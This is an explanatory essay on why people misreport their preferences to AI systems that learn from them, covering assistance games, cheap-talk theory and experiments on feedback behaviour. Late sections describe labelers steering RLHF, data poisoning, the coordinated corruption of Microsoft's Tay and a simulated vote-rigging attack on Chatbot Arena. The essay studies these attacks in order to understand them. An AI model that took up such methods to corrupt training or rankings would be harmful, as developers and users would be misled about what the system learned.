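# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems that learn from people

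## When does a person have reason to teach an AI system honestly?

Many AI systems learn what to do from people. Developers ask users which of two chatbot answers they prefer, video services log which videos viewers finish, and robots learn tasks by watching people do them. A report is any statement, rating, comparison, click or demonstration from which a system learns preferences. Strategic misreporting begins when a person notices that her reports will shape the system's later behaviour. She misreports if she chooses a report to influence that behaviour and it differs from what her true preferences would produce. For example, she might give a decent horror film one star so that the service will stop offering horror to the whole household.

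The issue bears directly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People called labelers compare pairs of outputs. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which output a person would favour, and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. RLHF therefore optimises for approval, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* as an imperfect proxy because it tends to neglect a decision's later effects. The approval may also be unreliable, because labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

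Whether a person gains by misreporting her preferences depends on what the system will do with the information. The theory starts from a setting where she gains nothing by misreporting.

### The assistance game

That setting is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as CIRL. It has two players, a person and a system. Before play, chance determines the starting state of the world and a reward parameter θ, which fixes how much the person values each outcome. The person sees θ, but the system has only a prior, a probability for each possible θ. The person also knows this prior. At each step, both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward R, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The common-payoff assumption is that the players share one reward and that it is the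 person's own.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method behind the name, infers from a person's behaviour the reward that the behaviour would maximise. It treats the person as an expert who acts as if no machine were present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this leaves out teaching. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it the task; a good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

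A person who shares a common payoff with an AI system has reason to teach it honestly. If the system knew θ, the parameter that describes her preferences, it would choose the action that is best for her. A false belief about θ can lead it to an equally good action or a worse one, but never to a better one. Giving the system information about θ is therefore worth some sacrifice to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that she has an incentive to teach and the system has an incentive to learn, although the reward includes no term for either activity.

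Laidlaw (2025) used this model to train a working assistant, AssistanceZero, for an assistance game set in Minecraft. In a human study, it significantly reduced the number of actions participants took to finish their buildings.

### Paperclips and staples

A simple example comes from the 2016 paper, and *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) retells it for general readers. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. The system initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The system observes her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

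Working alone, the person would make two paperclips or two staples, whichever she values more. If a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55, two staples are worth $1.10 and one of each is worth $1.00. When the AI system is learning from her, her best choice depends on how the system will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how she chooses. Russell resolves this by repeatedly working out each side's best response to the other until neither changes.

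A person who ignores the system makes two paperclips if θ is above ½, two staples if it is below, and one of each only at exactly ½. The system does best by acting on the average of the values of θ consistent with what she made. If she makes two paperclips, θ lies between ½ and 1 and averages ¾, so the system should make 90 paperclips, which are worth 67.5 in expectation, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. By the same reasoning, it should make 90 staples if she makes two staples. If she makes one of each, θ is ½, so it should make the mixed batch, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

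Now the person replies to that system. Her totals, counting both batches, are these:

| Person makes | System then makes | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2θ + 90θ = 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. It beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. She therefore makes one of each when θ is between these cut-offs. The system's replies stay the same, because two paperclips now imply a θ between 0.554 and 1, which still favours 90 paperclips, and one of each still implies an average θ of ½. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

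At 45 cents, the person therefore makes one of each. She gives up 10 cents on her own pair but gains 50 cents on the system's batch, because 50 of each are worth $50.00 to her and 90 staples are worth $49.50. The advantage over ignoring the system reaches almost $5 when θ is very close to ½, but averages about 27 cents on a total of $69 across all values of θ. The example proves that teaching can help, but gives no reason to expect a large gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a harder task with more room for teaching to help, in which a person steered a robot across a grid with rewards scattered over it. In their illustration, an expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot that learned from instructive demonstrations did significantly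 better.

Russell's remark that the system ends up acting just as it would if it knew her preferences exactly is very nearly right. A fully informed system would switch from staples to the mixed batch at θ = 4/9 ≈ 0.444, slightly below the cut-off of 0.446. Between these two values, the person would rather keep her two staples than give them up to correct the system.

### Teaching is different from lying

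The person at 45 cents is not lying under the most widely accepted definition, though her behavior can look deceitful because she acts as if she were indifferent between paperclips and staples when she is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, that definition requires a speaker who does not believe her statement and intends someone else to believe it. In the equilibrium above, the system infers from one of each that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which is true and is what she intends it to conclude.

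The case is less clear if the system assumes she is an expert acting alone, because it will then wrongly conclude that θ is exactly ½. But she gains nothing from this error, since the system would also have made 50 of each if she had given it the number 0.45. This suggests that we can tell whether a person is teaching or deceiving the system by whether she would be content for it to read her mind. A deceiver would lose by this, because her gain depends on the system's false belief.

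A pedagogic demonstration is one that someone alters to teach better, with no intent to mislead. Exaggeration is common in these demonstrations and doesn't indicate bad faith. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) notes from psychological research that human tutors often exaggerate the crucial parts of a task, because a good demonstration has to distinguish one goal from the others. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in computed solutions to larger games, where the person takes actions that are clearly suboptimal in themselves because they are better signals. In their kitchen example, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes, so choosing tomatoes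 immediately shows that the person wants soup.

Honest people and AI systems designed to help them can still misunderstand each other. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that knows it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who does not mind the grass walks on either if she is not trying to teach, but always crosses the grass if she is. A robot that expects teaching will therefore take a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, which is too strong an inference if the person was merely walking. Milli and Dragan proved that in any common-payoff game this mismatch does at least as badly as the opposite one, in which a teacher faces a literal robot, one that takes her behaviour at face value. This follows because teaching improves on plain behaviour when the robot is literal, and a literal robot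 is the best response to plain behaviour.

The meaning of a demonstration also depends partly on convention. Russell states that the paperclip game has only one equilibrium, but a reversed code is stable too. If the system responded to two staples by making 90 paperclips, a person who loved paperclips would do best to make two staples, and the system would interpret her choice correctly. She would lose a little because the two items she made herself would be staples, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer more carefully to the optimal equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how two players with no conflict of interest might arrive at a good code through repeated play. Their efficient learning algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed pair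 of strategies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Sometimes no honest signal can convey what a person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. The next block can go on top or at the side for the tall shape, but only at the side for the other. If the robot takes moves at face value and starts more than two-thirds confident in the tall shape, it will complete the tall shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to teach it will correctly interpret a block placed at the side, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed the block on top to make that clear.

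### When the payoffs differ

In all these cases the person wants the system to have the right belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for an employee who has his own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information, because a designer who could describe the correct reward could program it in. This holds only if the designer wants the machine to have the person's reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating the assistance game as a signalling game, an economic model in which a receiver acts on a message from an informed sender. The assistance game is a special case in which the receiver maximises the sender's utility. If the receiver does not, the sender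 may prefer the action that results from a false belief to the one that results from the truth.

A system's aims most often differ from its user's because it serves an operator who wants something else. Russell's example is the social media feed, whose algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Suppose a viewer enjoys celebrity gossip in small doses but has found that one click brings a week of it. She now scrolls past clips she would like to watch, hiding a real preference because the feed would use it to win more clicks. Similarly, if a system choosing between paperclips and staples put extra weight on staples, a person could gain by overstating her taste for paperclips.

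A system with no commercial motive can create the same temptation when it serves many people who disagree. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that maximises social welfare, the sum or average of everyone's true payoffs, while each person cares about her own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, so a person may do better by misrepresenting what she wants. Suppose three colleagues share an office whose thermostat averages the temperatures they ask for. Two want 20 degrees and one wants 22. If all are honest, the room settles at 20.7. The third can get 22 by asking for 26. The other two can then bring the room back to 20 by asking for 17 each, which leaves all three misreporting what they want.

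The thermostat's averaging rule is a mechanism, meaning a rule fixed in advance that turns reports into an outcome and sometimes into payments. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is a best choice under stated assumptions about the other people, for example that they are honest too. It is strategyproof, the strongest form of incentive compatibility, if truth is a best choice whatever the others report. Averaging is neither. A thermostat that took the median request would be strategyproof, provided that each colleague is happier the closer the room is to her favourite temperature. The one who wants 22 gets 20 whether she asks for 22 or 26, and asking for less than she wants can only make the room colder. But the median does not reflect how strongly anyone feels, and strategyproof rules are scarce. Fickinger and colleagues apply to AI a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved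 in 1973, which shows that only trivial rules are strategyproof in the general case. RLHF is not strategyproof either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that a labeler can steer the trained model by manipulating the probabilities with which she chooses.

Payment for feedback separates the payoffs in another way, because the person may care about the money but hardly at all about the system. For example, a student earns a few cents for each pair of answers she compares. The screen shows an AI's suggested verdict, so she accepts it and moves on. The developer could pay for accuracy, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result of Bastani and Cachon that such incentives can become prohibitively expensive as the AI improves, since workers can free-ride on suggestions that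 are nearly always right. Strictly, the student has not misreported, because she is not trying to influence the system. But the developer learns little about her own judgment from her clicks, and still has to make honest work worth her while.

### Error, inconsistency and sabotage

Reports can also be wrong because people make mistakes. Designers commonly model these mistakes by assuming that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how reliably she chooses well. Malik and colleagues use this model instead of assuming that the person is perfectly rational. In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and the system can infer the true preference from enough observations. Strategic misreports are biased in one direction, so collecting more of them from the same person only reinforces the system's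 false conclusion. A strategic misreporter who learns that the system has stopped learning no longer has a reason to pretend, but a person who makes mistakes will keep making them.

Inconsistency is a different problem, because there may be no single true preference for the reports to match. Russell imagines a person who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. Her choices are all sincere, but a system that assumes one fixed θ cannot represent them. It needs a richer model of what people can want.

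Sabotage is deliberate, like misreporting, but a saboteur wants the system to work badly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses poisoning, the corruption of training data, alongside strategic feedback, and the two can look alike in a dataset. A misreporter wants the system to work in her favor and will tell the truth once it serves her at least as well as any other report, so changing the rule or the payment can give her reason to be honest. Such changes don't give a saboteur that reason, so the developer has to detect the bad reports or limit the weight given to any one source.

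## Do people change what they show a system when they know it is learning?

It is hard to test whether people misreport what they want, because nobody can observe their true preferences directly. A listener who gives a song a thumbs-up may love it, or may only want to hear more from the same band. Experimenters therefore vary what people believe about the system and hold everything else constant. If behaviour changes, what people report depends on more than their taste. This does not show that they meant to steer the system or that it learned anything false, and there is less evidence on those two points.

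### Changing what people believe about the system

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed 657, after removing people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Participants each had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Before the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they gave one group the same instruction again, told another that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and told a third that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song. The player actually picked songs at random throughout, so participants' clicks did not affect what they heard next.

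The instructions had a large effect on how often people used likes and dislikes. People who believed that these mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among people who believed that listening time mattered most. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although these averages make it about 1.8. The group with no new information fell roughly midway between the two. People who thought that listening time counted varied it more from song to song, as if lingering on favourites and hurrying past the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

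A like in the music player costs nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied a case where changing one's behaviour costs money. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the sum.

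In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of the training. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. Participants responded to offers from an AI much as they did to offers from people, so the extra rejections came from knowing that an AI would learn from them rather than from playing against one.

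The paper plots the acceptance rates without listing them, but its test statistics imply a modest difference between the groups, about 0.36 standard deviations, in how often they accepted low offers. In a second experiment, with 339 people, the difference was between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. Rejecting an offer cost participants little in both experiments. Each received 5 per cent of her earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost her 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average.

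### Were participants just trying to please the experimenter?

Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to see and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who is told that an algorithm tracks likes may take this as a hint to use the like button.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain most of their findings. Their best evidence comes from a separate manipulation of incentives. At the start, they told half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Each person saw only one description, and neither suggested that any particular button mattered. Those who expected recommendations still used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked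 6.9 more times on other controls such as pause. They also spent less time on each song. One would expect this from people sorting through songs quickly to teach the system, although the promise of recommendations may also have made the task more interesting.

Cen and colleagues also make a less convincing argument. People told that listening time mattered used about three fewer likes and dislikes than the uninformed group, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were reasoning about the algorithm. The participants probably were, but someone who only wanted to be helpful would also stop pressing buttons that no longer seemed to matter.

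If people were pursuing better recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations than to those who did not. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of such a difference. They suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on likes whatever the instructions, because they had learned from commercial services that likes count. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain also adapted to what the algorithm was tracking. Habit and a wish to be helpful are both plausible reasons.

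The obvious worry in the ultimatum game was the webcam icon, because people who feel watched may behave better. Treiman and her colleagues later reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In one experiment, the researchers removed the icon and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The participants still knew that an AI was learning from them, so removing the icon reduced the feeling of being watched but didn't eliminate it.

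### What people say about their own clicks

An extra like can be sincere, so we cannot tell from the music player's counts how many people misreported. Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in everyday life. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and 25 per cent gave ambiguous answers.

These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 per cent average has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree. The sample does not represent the general population.

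The answers themselves are more informative, because some describe clear misreports. One participant admitted to giving a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they disliked, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". The false rating still gave useful information about the listener's taste, much like the exaggerated demonstrations of a good teacher. Other people hid their preferences. One withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to keep similar artists from filling the feed. Another liked and disliked the wrong YouTube videos so that the service could not pigeonhole them, then used their subscriptions to find what they wanted to watch. Some people avoided sending a signal by using private browsing or separate accounts.

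The promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to add 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. This fits with deliberate steering, since frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations. But it does not separate honest effort from pretence, because the same click can come from someone trying to help the system or someone trying to confuse it.

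### Paying to make an AI fairer

Someone who expects to meet an AI again has a selfish reason to reject its low offers, because rejecting them may teach it to offer more. In their second experiment, Treiman and colleagues removed this reason for one group by telling 107 people that the AI would face other participants in a later session, but never them. Another 127 people trained an AI that they expected to face, and 101 heard nothing about training.

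Both training groups rejected more low offers than the third group did, with no detectable difference between the two. Unlike in the first experiment, they also rejected more of the fair offers, mainly those of $4. So some people were willing to lose a little money to make an AI fairer to strangers. Treiman and colleagues note that participants may have hoped other people would train a fair AI for them in return. Larger stakes might also weaken the effect, since people accept more unfair offers when they have more money to lose.

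Later work makes calculated self-interest look less likely. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool reversed the AI's role in three experiments, so that it learned to respond to proposals that the participant, or someone else, would make in a later session. A participant who wanted money for herself should have accepted low offers, which would pay her immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But a person who thought carefully and cared about fairness would have done the same, so the choices alone don't show whether people used intuition or deliberation.

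People also kept up the behaviour when it no longer had a purpose. Participants in the 2024 study returned two or three days later and played again, knowing they were not training an AI. According to Government Technology, they played as they had in the first session, which had lasted only about five minutes. A purely strategic person would have stopped, and Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence as a habit. If they are right, a developer can't assume that people will return to their ordinary behaviour once training ends.

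The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three, told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the mention of training may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### When the training affects other people

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) examined how much people whose choices train a real algorithm care about the training's effects on others. They recruited 322 students at Goethe University Frankfurt and put them in pairs. One member of each pair, the dictator, chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave her at least as many points as the other option. An algorithm then used her 30 choices to predict what she would choose in a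 31st case, and made that choice for the pair. The experimenters paid out one of the 30 choices and the algorithm's choice, at one euro per 100 points.

Every dictator knew that she was training an algorithm. The five groups differed in what else depended on the training:

| Group | Consequences of the training | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The algorithm makes one choice for the dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% |
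| Externality | Her choices also help train the algorithm for a future pair | 34 | 71.1% |
| Offspring | As in Externality, and each player later gets half of what her counterpart in the future pair receives from the algorithm | 30 | 73.0% |
| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring, with a 50% chance that the two players swap these later payments | 31 | 58.7% |
| Switch | As in Baseline, with a 50% chance that the two players swap the payments from the algorithm's choice | 32 | 63.9% |

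Dictators who knew that their choices would affect a future pair were no less selfish than those in the baseline group. But the groups were small, and the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 9, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Selfish choices fell from 73.0 to 58.7 per cent when the dictator might later receive the other player's share. Self-interest explains part of the fall, because generosity to the other player could now benefit the dictator. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a purely selfish dictator would give the other player's payoff a weight of 0.1 in this situation, up from zero. The weight they estimated from people's choices rose by more: 0.16 when the dictator was ahead and 0.29 when she was behind. The risk of ending up in the other player's position seems to have made people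 fairer than their financial interest required.

This appears to conflict with the ultimatum experiments, in which people made sacrifices for strangers, but the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who did not. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the training and varied who would feel its effects. Neither study found that people behaved differently when strangers would bear those effects, unless their own payoff was also uncertain. Being fair also cost more in Frankfurt, where a dictator could lose euros rather than cents.

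Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, who found that people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine rather than a person.

### Workers who may be training their replacements

The conflict of interest is sharper at work, where an employee may be teaching a system that will later do her job. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which half of the workers watched a video explaining that AI could learn from records of their behaviour, including their survey responses. The other half watched an equivalent video that did not mention AI training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing survey data they had already provided. Of the workers told about AI training, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The workers told about AI training were also less willing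 to take part in future surveys at their existing wage.

The researchers explain this with an economic model. Knowledge that a worker reveals today can help build an AI that substitutes for her, which weakens her position when she next negotiates her pay, so she may do better by keeping it to herself. The model is close to the theory of misreporting, except that the worker withholds a report instead of falsifying one. The experiment could not have tested for falsification, because the data already existed and participants could only hand it over or refuse.

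In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026), knowledge workers created materials containing their professional expertise and decided whether to let other people or AI systems reuse them. The type of user mainly affected whether participants shared, and had much less effect on what they shared. Participants thought about helping others when the user was a person, but when it was an AI they worried about losing control, being replaced and how others would govern the later use of their work. The typical response to AI reuse was therefore to withhold expertise rather than share a doctored version.

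A developer can see that someone has refused, whereas a false report looks like an honest one. But the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Harvard D3 points out that the employees whose expertise a company most needs could be the most aware of what they stand to lose. If they refuse, a system trained on the rest would learn from less expert people, even if every report was honest.

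Surveys suggest that such reluctance is common, but they measure it loosely. In a survey of 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany by the consultancy Adaptavist, more than a third said they were hoarding expertise because they feared that AI would replace their roles (Information Age, *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*). Another survey, by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, found that 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. According to Fortune (2026), this could include refusing to use AI tools, and some workers had tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. Such tampering would distort the evidence a company uses to judge its AI, but refusing to use a tool does not give it false information. Writer sells AI agents to businesses, so it has a commercial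 interest in the subject.

Fear of replacement may not be the only motive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs. If he is right, a worker could have reason to resist AI even if she expected to keep her job.

### Effects on the trained system

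The music experiment and the 2023 ultimatum games measured what people did, not how well a system performed after learning from them. Whether altered behaviour harms a system also depends on what its developer wants it to learn. The extra rejections will skew the predictions of an AI meant to learn which offers people normally accept, but they may be better evidence than ordinary play for an AI meant to learn what people consider fair. Lauren Treiman told Government Technology that if drivers took extra care because they were training a self-driving car, the car would learn to drive perfectly, which could be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights.

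A company can also misread an apparent success. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that tests a new recommendation algorithm and sees the number of likes go up. The platform would normally adopt the new algorithm, but users may enjoy its suggestions less and be clicking "like" more often to correct it.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users intentionally taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and that Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. The case shows that a coordinated minority can corrupt a system that learns from the public. It is little evidence of how often ordinary users misreport their preferences, because the users who sabotaged Tay were not trying to get a chatbot that served them better.

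Public rankings of AI models face similar pressure, since developers and their supporters have an interest in the result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated how much organised voting could change the ranking. To avoid contaminating the real ranking, the researchers ran a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models. A few hundred new votes, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to improve a model's position. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. The study did not measure how often anyone has rigged votes on the real site.

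## How much can a system learn from free talk if it wants something else?

Giving a song a thumbs-up takes almost no effort and commits the listener to nothing, and the music service cannot check whether she means it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can convey everything a person knows if she and the system have the same interests, but it conveys nothing useful if their interests are exactly opposed, because she would send only reports that mislead. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information cheap talk can convey between these extremes.

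### A tenant and a thermostat

Suppose a landlord pays for a tenant's heating and installs an AI system to control it. The tenant tells the system how warm she likes her flat, and it picks a temperature. The landlord wants the tenant to be happy but also wants a lower bill. The best temperature for him is always half a degree below her favourite, so he has programmed the system to aim for that.

In the model, x is the action the system would choose if it knew the person's preferences. The person wants x + b, where b is the bias, the distance between the two sides' ideal actions. Only she knows x, and the system treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She sends a report and the system takes an action a. The system loses (a − x)² and the person loses (a − x − b)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. With these losses, the system's best action is the average of the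 values of x that fit the report. If the scale from 0 to 1 stands for 16 to 26 degrees, a disagreement of half a degree is a bias of 1/20.

Fully honest reporting cannot last. If the system takes reports at face value, a tenant whose x is 20 degrees but who wants 20.5 can get it by reporting 20.5. If every tenant adds half a degree, the system should subtract half a degree, but then tenants gain by adding a whole degree, and each further correction encourages a larger exaggeration. Whenever the system can work out a tenant's x precisely, it will choose x, so she would rather send the report of a tenant with a slightly higher x.

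Wolitzky (2024) illustrates an exception with a small example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. If x can take only a few widely spaced values, a person with a small bias may gain nothing by lying. Suppose the possible values are 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and a tenant whose true value is 18 wants 18.5. Honesty leaves her half a degree too cold, but claiming 20 would leave her a degree and a half too warm. She has no reason to lie as long as her bias, b, is at most half the gap between neighbouring values. The preferences themselves have to be this far apart, so a developer cannot produce the effect by putting fewer buttons on the screen.

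### Why honest talk becomes vague

When x can take any value, the person can credibly say only which of several intervals it lies in. Suppose tenants say "cool", "medium" or "warm", and the system answers each word with the midpoint of the interval of x for which tenants use it. The arrangement is stable only if a tenant on the border between two words is indifferent between the two answers. Her favourite temperature must then lie halfway between them. If the cuts between intervals are t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, this condition at the cut t_n is:

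t_n + b = ½ [ (t_{n−1} + t_n)/2 + (t_n + t_{n+1})/2 ]

Rearranging it gives:

t_{n+1} − t_n = (t_n − t_{n−1}) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The person is always tempted to claim a little more than the truth, so the next interval up has to be long enough that claiming to be in it would overshoot what she wants.

If the first interval has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. For the tenant, with b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. She says "cool" if x is below 17.3 degrees, "medium" if it is between 17.3 and 20.7, and "warm" if it is higher. The system responds with 16.7, 19.0 or 23.3 degrees. A tenant whose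 x is at the upper cut wants about 21.2 degrees, which is equally far from 19.0 and 23.3.

An interval of length L leaves the system with an average squared error of L²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability L. Adding L³/12 over the three intervals gives a loss of about 0.016, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, when the system knows nothing, so talk removes 81 per cent of the loss. The remaining error is still large compared with the disagreement that caused it. A typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.3 degrees, although the two sides' ideal temperatures are only half a degree apart.

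This hurts the person too. Her average loss is 0.018 here, since it always equals the system's loss plus b². If she could be honest and have the system rely on it, she would lose only b², or 0.0025. She exaggerates because she gains by it whenever the system believes her, but she would be better off if neither she nor any other tenant could exaggerate.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form, so a cleverer code cannot avoid the problem in a single message. For any two neighbouring answers, some person is indifferent between them, and both her ideal action and the system's ideal action for her lie between those answers. The answers must therefore be at least b apart, so only a limited number fit on the scale. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but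 they supplied a correct proof and the theorem still holds.

The amount of information falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias b | In the heating example | Most intervals | System's loss | Share of the no-information loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 degrees | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 degrees | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 1 degree | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 degrees | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
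| 0.25 or more | 2.5 degrees or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1, so the system learns nothing once b reaches 1/4. At b = 1/4, the tenant with the lowest possible x, 16 degrees, wants 18.5. If she reveals her x she gets 16, and if she says nothing she gets 21, the middle of the range. Both are 2.5 degrees from what she wants, so even she has no reason to reveal it.

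### Strategic vagueness and honest vagueness

The tenant who says "medium" knows exactly what temperature she wants, but she stays vague because the system would use a more exact answer against her. Replacing the three words with a slider marked in tenths of a degree would not help. She could pick any number in the middle band, and the system could conclude no more from it than from "medium".

An equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing also exists at every level of bias, even zero. If the system ignores reports, the person has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the system is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling. Both sides do better on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect that outcome. Wolitzky credits Chen, Kartik and Sobel with later giving the idea formal support. Everyone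 in the model is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so a person who says she has the lowest x ought to be believed, and in any equilibrium with fewer intervals than possible, she would gain by saying so. But this argument assumes that the system pays attention to reports. If users have decided that a "not interested" button does nothing, they will give the developer little evidence that their clicks are informative.

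Reports can be just as coarse when nobody has a motive to distort them. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat prompting a chatbot as cheap talk, in which the user knows the task, the model receives only her words, and their objectives may differ. They identify two sources of error, neither of which involves lying, and prove that some error remains however much data or computing power the developer adds.

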